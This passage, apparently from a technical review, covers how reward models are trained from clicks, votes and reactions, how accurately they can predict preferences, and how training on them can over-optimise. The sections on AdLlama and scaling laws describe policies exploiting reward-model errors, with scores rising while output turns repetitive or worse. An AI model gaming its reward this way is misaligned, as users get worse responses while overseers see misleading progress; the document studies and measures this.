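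Lee and colleagues also tried both methods on real text, using 800 training prompts and scores from existing reward models in place of human labels. Pairwise training was clearly better once each prompt had at least 64 scored responses, though few chat products have that many labelled responses to one prompt. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the average shortfall from the best available response by 9.7% to 24%, depending on which reward model supplied the scores.

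Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the form of the loss matters less, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which an ordinary classifier can also do. They support this with more than 12,000 training runs, and see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. But they study annotation, where someone deliberately judges both responses, and don't cover user feedback logs, where the topic affects who reacts.

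An experiment at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, supports the view that the data matters more than the loss. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict which subject line would get more people to click on an emailed post. For each post, they used its opening words as the subject line for some users and a line written by ChatGPT for others, and counted the line with the higher click rate as the winner. They trained one model to predict whether a single line was a winner, and another to pick the winner when given both lines. The first was right 66.85% of the time and the second 64.82%.

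The pointwise model did slightly better here because, or at least although, its labels were already relative. A "yes" meant that the line had beaten another line for the same post, so a popular subject such as a lost dog gave neither line an advantage. (Both accuracies are modest. ChatGPT's line won in only 40% of the examples, so a model that always chose the opening words would be right about 60% of the time.)

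### AdLlama: pairs of ads that differ only in their text

The largest test of this approach comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model, AdLlama, to write ad text that people click on. Meta uses AdLlama in a tool that suggests variations on advertisers' text.

The researchers used records from an older feature that let advertisers submit several texts of their own for one ad. The picture, title and targeting criteria stayed the same, so they could pair two texts and mark the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, which gave about 7 million pairs. They then trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

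They also tried pointwise training, with each text's click-through rate as its label, but the resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts. This may be because click-through rates depend much more on the type of business than on the text. Suppose that restaurant ads get clicks from 4% of viewers and estate agents' ads from 1%, and that two texts for the same ad are typically 0.2 percentage points apart. If half the ads are of each kind, a model that predicts 2.5% for everything has an average squared error of 2.26 squared percentage points. Recognising the type of business reduces that to 0.01. This removes over 99% of the error without the model learning which text is better, and learning that would reduce the error only slightly more. In a matched pair, both texts are for the same ad, so the model can only use differences between the texts to predict which gets more clicks.

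The policy was a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, which Meta had already fine-tuned to imitate rewritten ads, some by a larger language model and some by contractors. The researchers trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

The middle term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last term penalizes length, because without it the policy wrote ads that were too long. If α were 0.01, an ad of 100 tokens would need a score 0.5 higher than an ad of 50 tokens to earn the same reward. Even with these penalties, the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive during training while its score kept rising. The researchers therefore chose an earlier version of the policy, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small amount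 of human labelling.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model it started from. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), or about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Without adjustment for differences between advertisers, the estimated rates were 3.44% and 3.04%.

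AdLlama is the imitation model with extra training, so the test fairly measures what that training added. It doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do, because every group of advertisers had AI suggestions. It also doesn't show that pairs were necessary, because no group had a policy trained with the pointwise reward model.

Some of the gain may also have come from the number of text variations. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more of them, though no more ads. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so having more to choose from could improve results even if the average text were no better.

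Clicks are themselves a substitute for purchases, which are what advertisers usually want. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that purchases are too rare to give a usable signal. An ad that promises a bigger discount than the shop offers could attract clicks while driving customers away, and neither the reward model nor the test's main result would reflect the lost customers.

### Who saw each text

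Ads with the same targeting can still reach different audiences, because Meta's system predicts who will respond to each ad and shows it to them. If it shows one text mainly to people who click on ads often, that text will look better than it is. This weakens Jiang and colleagues' argument that they can attribute the difference in clicks to the text because everything else was the same.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, compared the people who saw each version in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests for advertisers. Across 86 characteristics, 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. Many of those tests deliberately varied the audience or budget. Among tests whose versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bids, the figure was still 14.4%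 for ads meant to produce purchases or similar actions. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024) reports the same pattern from an experiment on a major ad platform.

These figures show that holding an advertiser's settings constant isn't enough to prevent bias, but they don't measure the bias in AdLlama's pairs, which came from a different tool. The later A/B test of AdLlama avoids this problem because Meta assigned the advertisers at random and its delivery system served both groups.

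### How often the wrong text wins

Even with identical audiences, the better text can lose by chance. Take two texts with true click rates of 2.0% and 2.2%. With 1,000 views each, they get 20 and 22 clicks on average. But the difference between them varies from one trial to the next with a standard deviation of about 6.4 clicks, three times the difference that matters. The better text comes out ahead about 62% of the time, if ties count as half:

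| Views of each text | Chance that the better text wins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 84% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

To be right 95% of the time, a developer would need about 28,000 views of each.

Wrong labels can make AdLlama's reward model look less accurate than it is. On pairs kept out of training, it chose the text with more clicks per view only about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If all the pairs were like the second row of the table, only 67% of the labels would be right, so even a perfect reward model would score 67%. A measured 57% would then mean that the model picked the truly better text about 70% of the time. If 90% of the labels were right, it would mean that the model did so only 59% of the time. Jiang and colleagues set a minimum of 2,000 views, so many of their labels are probably better than the second row suggests.

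Random label errors do less harm when training on many pairs than when testing a single pair. If labels are right 67% of the time, training on many similar pairs still gives the better response a higher score, but by a smaller margin. A developer can also drop doubtful pairs. Zeng and colleagues removed posts with fewer than 300 emails, and pairs in which the click rate for ChatGPT's text was within 10% of the rate for the opening words.

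Because the second rule uses a fixed ratio, it is most likely to keep pairs with no real difference when samples are small. Suppose each line goes to 300 people and both have a true click rate of 5%. Chance alone would push the ratio outside the rule's limits more than three-quarters of the time, and the pair would stay in the data with a meaningless winner. With 100,000 emails each, this would almost never happen. A better rule would compare the difference in click rates with its standard error.

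*From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which deals with suggested questions in a chat product, uses the reward model itself to handle the noise. One version of the model predicts both a score and the score's uncertainty, and the policy's reward falls as the uncertainty rises. The policy is therefore rewarded less for suggestions whose high scores might be accidental.

### Creating pairs that the log doesn't have

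When many people see the same item, a developer can randomly show them different versions, as Nextdoor did. On an ad platform, the developer also has to keep the delivery system from showing each version to different kinds of people. Burtch and colleagues recommend setting both ads to reach as many people as possible, rather than to get clicks or purchases, and giving them the same audience, budget, bids, schedule and manually chosen placement. In a test of five ads set up this way, they found no sign that the audiences differed.

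Most chat prompts occur only once, so nobody can collect 28,000 views of two answers. Instead, the same user can choose between several options. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes an image editor that shows three suggestions for the next edit, drawn at random from a longer list. When a user clicks on one, it counts as better than any suggestion above it that the user passed over. Suggestions below it don't count, because the user may not have read that far. This produced 173,071 pairs. The rule reduces the effect of position, but a click on the first suggestion gives no pair.

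*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* proposes that search engines swap neighbouring results at random. Each result is then on top about half the time, and the advantage of the higher position evens out over many users. The same method works for two chatbot answers shown side by side. People will vote on such pairs in large numbers if the product is built around voting. Sun and colleagues cite a public site where users' votes supplied more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models. In an ordinary assistant, reading two answers is a chore, so a developer would probably ask for comparisons only occasionally.

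Some methods make comparison pairs without human raters. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) takes successive replies from educational conversations and treats the first as better than the next, because it usually answers the original question more directly. This produced 65,606 pairs from 26,621 conversations. The paper warns that this is a rule of thumb for short, factual dialogues. The labels come from the order of the replies rather than from users' judgements, so a reward model trained on them learns to score direct replies higher whether or not users prefer them.

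A small set of real pairs can also help label a larger set of single responses. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), the model first learns from the pairs to score winners above losers. It then sets a threshold between the two groups and labels each unpaired response a winner or a loser depending on whether its score is above or below the threshold. A single threshold requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and training on comparisons within a prompt doesn't ensure this.

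If a developer can't collect pairs, they can try to remove the conversation's effect from each label. Lee and colleagues point to statistical methods that do this with one response per prompt. In a simple version, one model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up from the conversation before the response, and the reward model learns from the difference between that prediction and what the user did. In the example with cheerful and frustrated users, if half the responses are good, the predictions would be about 19% for cheerful users and 3% for frustrated ones. A thumbs-up from a frustrated user would then count for more than one from a cheerful user, and a frustrated user's silence would count against the response much less than a cheerful user's. This works only if similar conversations received different kinds of response. If the chatbot always answers frustrated users in the same flat tone,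 the first model's predictions will include the effect of the tone as well as the mood, and the log will have no data on how those users respond to a warmer reply.

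## How accurately user preferences can be predicted

A reward model that picks the response a user prefers 65% of the time may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on what causes its errors. Better training removes only some of those causes.

| Cause of error | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree | Some readers like a short answer and others a detailed one | Nothing, as long as every user gets the same prediction |
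| Labels are wrong | A user taps the wrong icon | More careful labels, or several for each response |
| The model lacks information about the user | A beginner and an expert send the same question | The user's history or stated preferences |
| New responses differ from the training data | The policy has started to use tables, which are rare in the old logs | Fresh labels on the current policy's responses |

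### The best possible score

Suppose that a share $q$ of users prefers response A to response B, and that the reward model sees only the prompt and the two responses. It then has to make the same prediction for everyone. Predicting A is right for a share $q$ of users, predicting B is right for a share $1-q$, and choosing at random gives a result in between. So

$$\text{accuracy} \le \max(q,\,1-q)$$

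For a test with many pairs, the best possible accuracy is the majority's share of users, averaged over the pairs. If users split 90–10 on half of the pairs and 60–40 on the other half, the best possible accuracy is 75%.

The maximum accuracy of a reward model rises when it has more information about the user. If 60% of users are experts who want a short answer and 40% are beginners who want a long one, a model with no information about expertise can predict the preferred length at most 60% of the time, but with that information it could do so every time.

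Developers rarely know $q$, because most pairs get only one vote. Second opinions on a sample of pairs help to narrow it down. Two people picked at random agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. If $A$ is the average agreement over all the pairs, then

$$A \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\big)$$

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, the best possible reward model would agree with a rater on between 73% and 84% of them. The figure is 73% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. A reward model can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with one another, because it can always predict the majority's choice, while a second rater is sometimes in the minority.

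### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. To test how well predictions carry over to new people, they divided the training raters into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out.

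By the formula above, a model that makes one prediction per pair could have been right for these raters at most 73% to 84% of the time. The reward models therefore scored 3 to 14 percentage points below the best possible accuracy on new people.

Other datasets show more disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines two in which several people judged the same responses. In MultiPref, raters made opposite judgements about which response was better overall for 45.6% of pairs, including pairs with only one dissenter. They agreed completely on harmlessness in 87.1% of cases. In HelpSteer2, 24.3% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The paper also cites agreement of about 63% on Anthropic's preference data, which would limit accuracy to somewhere between 63% and 75%.

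Wang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The predicted scores fell into separate clusters for 63.2% of the responses on which raters were polarised, but also for 37.6% of those on which ratings were close together. The model can therefore predict disagreement to some extent, but with many false alarms. Its uncertainty was more useful for filtering out unreliable predictions. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs from the RMB benchmark rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the 30% it was least certain about were left out.

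### Wrong labels

Suppose a reward model is right 90% of the time and 20% of the test labels are wrong at random. The prediction matches the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so the model scores 74%. A perfect model would score 80%.

In general, if $a$ is the true accuracy, $e$ the share of wrong labels and $m$ the measured accuracy,

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

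A developer who measures 65% accuracy against user labels, and knows that 20% of the labels are wrong, can infer a true accuracy of 75%. This works only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. If hurried users tend to pick the longer answer, and the model has learned to do the same, their shared mistakes will inflate the measured score. A model that reproduced every labelling mistake would score 100% but be right only 80% of the time.

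A single vote per pair can't show whether an unexpected choice was a mistake or a minority view. Asking some people to judge the same pair again a few weeks later would help, since a person who changes their answer probably had no firm preference.

Better labels also improve training. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 paper on reward models built from public preference data, compared several ways of checking labels. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their corrections raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had preference attributes, search engines and strong language models, the gain was 3.2 points. The paper also found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced no improvement over the initial model. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out in a dataset of that size, so many of the mistakes may have been systematic. Ordinary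 users seldom check answers as carefully as these annotators did.

### Predicting votes in Chatbot Arena

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used test of preference prediction. The test is the human-preference part of a benchmark called PPE. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The test has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on responses by 20 models. A reward model predicts a vote correctly if it gives the higher score to the response that won, and ties don't count.

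Each voter in PPE wrote the prompt whose responses they judged, so PPE is closer to user feedback than a test based on paid raters. But people who visit a site to compare chatbots may vote differently from typical users of an assistant.

In 2026, Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight existing reward models on this test. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) gives scores for five small models that write out an assessment before choosing.

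| Method | Accuracy on PPE votes |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the longer response | 59.8% |
| Eight existing reward models | 59.2% to 64.6% |
| WildReward-8B | 62.5% |
| Five models that write out an assessment | 57.1% to 63.8% |
| GPT-4o as an LLM judge | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3-8B | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% to 79.8% |

Many of these reward models barely beat the rule of choosing the longer response, and some do worse. Frick and colleagues also scored models on only those votes where the shorter response won. The length rule was right on 6% of these votes, and several reward models were right on less than half, so they usually scored the longer response higher even though users preferred the shorter one. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did best on these votes, at 62.7%, but its overall accuracy was only 59.3%. Training against two reward models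 with similar overall accuracy can therefore produce quite different policies.

The highest scores suggest that the others are well short of the limit. PPE has one vote per pair, so we can't estimate the limit from how often raters agree, but if a model can predict 79.8% of votes it hasn't seen, the limit must be about that high or higher. The main doubt is whether the training data included any test votes or close copies of them. Frick and colleagues call this kind of leakage "a very real possibility" for their benchmark and suggest replacing the votes with new ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* drew its data from more than 40 public sources, so a test on fresh votes would be more convincing.

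The base model also mattered. Training on the same 26 million pairs gave 70.6% with Qwen3-8B and 77.3% with Llama-3.1-8B, a bigger difference than between the smallest and largest Qwen3 versions. A September 2026 comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* has scores from 52.3% to 70.6%. Its only closed models are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so it doesn't show how well today's strongest models would do.

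### From test scores to trained policies

Frick and colleagues also tested whether accurate reward models produce better policies. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, they paired the response it rated highest for each prompt with another of the 16, and used these pairs for DPO training. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes in six days, including votes on some models without this training for comparison.

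| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE votes | Resulting policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| (starting model) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
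| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The two most accurate reward models produced the two best policies, but among the other seven, accuracy was only loosely related to policy rank, and four of the nine produced no improvement over the starting model. The largest lead here was 38 points, which means winning about 55% of votes on the usual scale for such ratings.

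Accuracy predicted the policies' scores better than the other measures the researchers calculated from the votes, with a correlation of up to 0.77. With only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results also somewhat inflates the correlation. Accuracy was still more informative than RewardBench, an older benchmark, on which higher scores went with worse policies in this experiment.

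A reward model's accuracy on its weakest types of prompt was an even better predictor, with a correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training, even if the reward model's average accuracy is high.

A reward model's good test score may not lead to a good policy. PPE's pairs usually come from two different language models, whereas training compares responses from a single policy, which are often more alike. These responses also change as training proceeds. If a developer splits old logs at random, the test data will closely resemble the training data and won't reveal errors on new kinds of response. Holding out whole users, as Ouyang and colleagues did with OpenAI's customers, and testing on conversations with a newer policy gives a more realistic estimate of accuracy.

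Another reason is that choosing the best of many responses depends on the very highest scores, which may be errors. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) studied this with the part of PPE that has checkable answers, such as maths problems. On each of five benchmarks, 14 scoring methods (reward models and a simple length rule) were used to pick the best of 32 answers. In 30 of the 70 cases, the method did worse than always taking the answer in the same position, such as the seventeenth, when that position was chosen afterwards as the one with the best results. An answer's position carries no information about its quality, so this baseline should be very easy to beat.

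Pairwise accuracy still ranked the methods by how much they lost through poor choices better than the other statistics compared there (median rank correlation of 0.86). It is therefore a reasonable way to choose between reward models, but it doesn't show that the chosen model will improve a policy.

### Rare reactions

Plain accuracy is almost useless for judging predictions of something as rare as a heart reaction. If 0.1% of messages get a heart, a program that always predicts "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time.

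AUROC doesn't depend on how common hearts are, because it compares a random message that got a heart with a random message that didn't. The model that Han and colleagues trained at Meta had an AUROC of 0.85. That is a strong result, but it doesn't mean the model can pick out the messages that will get hearts.

Assume that the scores of messages with and without hearts follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.85 then means that the two averages are 1.47 standard deviations apart. A threshold set at the average score of messages with hearts catches half of those messages, along with 7.1% of the messages without hearts. In a million messages, this gives:

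| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Got a heart | 500 | 500 |
| Got no heart | about 71,300 | about 927,700 |

Only 0.7% of the messages above the threshold got a heart, so predicting a heart for these messages is wrong more than 99% of the time. The score is still informative, because 0.7% is seven times the average rate. The method's overall accuracy is 92.8%, which is lower than the accuracy of always predicting no heart.

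The result also depends on how the developer puts the test data together. If 10% of the test messages had a heart instead of 0.1%, 44% of the messages above the same threshold would have one, but the AUROC would still be 0.85.

AUROC doesn't show whether a model relies on the type of conversation. Suppose that half of all messages come from warm conversations, where 0.19% get a heart, and half from practical ones, where 0.01% do. A model that recognised only the type of conversation would have an AUROC of about 0.73, yet it would give every response to the same prompt the same score. Before using a reward model for training, a developer should also test whether it can rank several responses to the same prompt.

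### Why averages are easier to predict

A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot needs to know how many users react, not which ones. Across many messages, most of the randomness in individual reactions averages out. If a message has a 0.1% probability of getting a heart, the standard deviation of the outcome is 3.2 percentage points, about thirty times that probability. For the heart rate across a million such messages, it is 0.003 points, about 3% of the rate. This helps explain how the average scores from Meta's model could have a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the heart rate between chatbot versions.

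Even a weak predictor can rank two versions correctly if it predicts enough votes. Suppose that users prefer version X to version Y in 60% of votes, and that a reward model predicts the user's choice correctly 60% of the time, whichever version the user chose. It will pick X in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, which greatly underestimates X's lead. With 100 predicted votes, it would put X ahead only about two-thirds of the time, but with 10,000 it would almost always do so.

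Combining a reward model's predictions over many comparisons shows which version users prefer only if the model's errors don't favour one version. Suppose users prefer X to Y in 60% of cases, and the model is right 55% of the time when they prefer X and 65% of the time when they prefer Y. Its overall accuracy is 59%, but it favours X in only 47% of cases. More data would make this wrong result look more certain.

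In Frick and colleagues' test, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any reward model at predicting individual votes (56.6%), but its ranking of the 20 language models correlated at 0.95 with the ranking based on users' votes. As the earlier table shows, the policy trained with it was no better than the starting model. Across all nine policies, how well a reward model ranked language models was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy trained with it. A reward model whose average scores are accurate is useful for checking a new version before release, but training depends on the differences between its scores for individual responses.

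### Predictions for a particular user

If 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a reward model trained on their comparisons gives the short answer a score about 0.41 higher. Training can turn this modest preference into a nearly fixed habit. With the KL penalty described earlier, the policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

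With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a short answer that started out as likely as the long one would end up more than 600 million times as likely. Real training stops well before this point, but it still makes the short answer more likely, so the 40% who want a long answer get one less often.

Comparisons don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a short answer to a long one, while the other 40% find the short one useless. The long answer is better for users overall, but the reward model still gives the short one a higher score.

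Personalised reward models try to predict what a particular user would prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and another that avoided them. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, with the first slightly higher. For meeting the user's wishes, they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

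The researchers trained five reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, including an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table also lists two general models they didn't train.

| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (not personalised) | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
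| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (general) | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

GPO and VPL beat the ordinary model by 6 to 10 points in two areas and were slightly worse in the third. PAL performed close to chance. None of the personalised models matched InternLM2-7B-Reward, a general reward model of similar size. The comparison puts the personalised models at a disadvantage, because several of these methods normally learn from many choices by the same person, and here each user had only one question.

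The gains also can't simply be credited to knowledge of the user, because Ma and colleagues withheld users' histories from the reward models by default. When they added the raw history to the prompt, accuracy fell. Training a separate model to turn the history into a list of the user's likely wishes often raised accuracy above the level without a history. With a list of the user's actual wishes, accuracy was nearly perfect, so the main difficulty is working out what someone wants from their earlier requests.

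The evidence is weak for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a reliable guide to trained policies. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance. In addition, a model wrote the answers to fit each user's list, and nobody asked the users which answer they preferred.

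### Correcting an average with a small random sample

A developer who needs an accurate average can use prediction-powered inference, which combines many predictions with a few real labels. The satisfaction estimates for the OpenHands coding agent were made with this method. When $\lambda$ is 1 in the formula given there, the estimate is the average prediction minus the average overestimate in the labelled sample.

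Suppose a reward model predicts that users were satisfied with 70% of 100,000 responses. The developer picks another 400 responses at random and asks the users whether they were satisfied, and all of them answer. The model had predicted that 71% were satisfied, but only 62% were. Its predictions are therefore 9 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate for the 100,000 responses is 70 − 9 = 61%.

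The 400 answers alone would give 62%, with a margin of error of 4.8 points. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and far more predictions than answers, adding the predictions multiplies that margin by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and answers. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the margin to 3.4 points, the same as collecting 784 answers without predictions. STaRS achieved a correlation of 0.46 for search summaries, which would give a margin of 4.2 points, equivalent to about 507 answers. Poor predictions only slightly reduce the number of answers needed, but they don't bias the estimate because the answers come from a random sample.

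Letting users choose whether to answer reintroduces the selection bias described earlier. Each version of a chatbot also needs its own sample, because the size of the error can change. Suppose the model predicts 74% satisfaction for a new version, 4 points more than for the old one. In a random sample of 400 responses from the new version, the model predicts 75%, but only 60% of users are satisfied. The corrected estimate is 74 − 15 = 59%, compared with 61% for the old version. The predicted gain becomes a 2-point loss, with a margin of error of about 4.8 points even at a correlation of 0.7. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 2,300 answers for each version.

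## Training on predicted feedback and on live feedback

A reward model affects users only once a developer uses its scores. The simplest way to use them is best-of-N, which generates N responses and shows the user the highest-scoring one, as in Chai's app. The policy doesn't change, so a developer can switch the selection off at any time, but each reply takes about N times as much compute to generate.

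A developer can avoid that overhead by using the reward model to select responses before release. The developer can fine-tune on the highest-scoring responses, or pair the best and worst responses to each prompt for DPO. Reinforcement learning can also teach the model to write responses that the starting model would almost never have written.

### How far best-of-N moves a policy

Best-of-N has a standard formula for the KL divergence from the starting model. Line up all the possible responses to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest, and let $u$ be a response's position on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Choosing the best of N makes a response at position $u$ more or less likely by a factor of $Nu^{N-1}$, which is N at the top and almost zero at the bottom. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over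 the winning responses:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The second step works because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of N. With N = 4, the result is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The highest-scoring of four responses gets a higher reward model score than a fifth, separately drawn response 80% of the time, because each of the five is equally likely to score highest.

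Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that both figures are upper limits. The formula assumes that the policy never writes the same response twice. If a prompt has only two possible answers, each equally likely, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.46, and the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 for any N, whereas the formula gives 5.9 for N = 1,000. The formula is close for long chat replies, which rarely repeat, but can be far too high for a yes-or-no answer or a short code completion.

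### Why a higher score can mean a worse response

Choosing the response that a reward model scores highest favors both good responses and ones the model overrates. If the model's errors are independent of true quality, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead in score is error. If the errors have three times the variance of true quality, three-quarters of the lead is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that under these assumptions true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

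Quality falls when the errors are worst on unusual responses. Suppose that 1% of responses are of a kind that users strongly dislike (3 standard deviations below average) but that the reward model ranks above everything else. The other 99% have errors as large as the differences in their quality. The averages then work out as follows:

| N | KL divergence, at most | Chance that an overrated response wins | Average true quality |
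|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | −0.55 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | Almost 100% | −3.00 |

The average score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the scores would mistake over-optimisation for steady progress. Testing the reward model on a few hundred ordinary responses could easily miss the fault, because only a handful of them would be the kind it overrates.

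### What the scaling experiments found

Gao and colleagues measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and the gold model then judged the responses that those smaller models favoured. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

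$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ reflects the early gain in quality and $\beta$ the loss that grows with distance. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers fitted this curve on values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

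Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of all sizes performed barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. Their theory puts the achievable gain at roughly

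$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would justify raising it by half, and would raise the best achievable gain by about 22%, ignoring constants.

The best gain in their experiments did grow about this slowly, even when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's own ranking. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest reward model a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). They chose among or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

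Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't eliminate over-optimisation.

In the experiments with gold models, the same model supplied the labels and scored the outcome. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup doesn't capture any gap between the labels and what people want. When the labels are hearts or copies, that gap could well do more harm than the errors these experiments measured.

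### Controls on over-optimisation

The usual control is to limit the policy's KL distance from its starting point, either with a fixed budget or through the penalty $\beta$ in the training objective. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The policy stopped moving sooner, but its gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The reward model's scores can't be used to choose the limit, because they keep rising after the gold score peaks.

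Early stopping therefore depends on evidence from outside the reward model. The developer saves versions of the policy during training and compares them using human judgements, an A/B test, or at least a reward model trained on different data, as Meta did with AdLlama.

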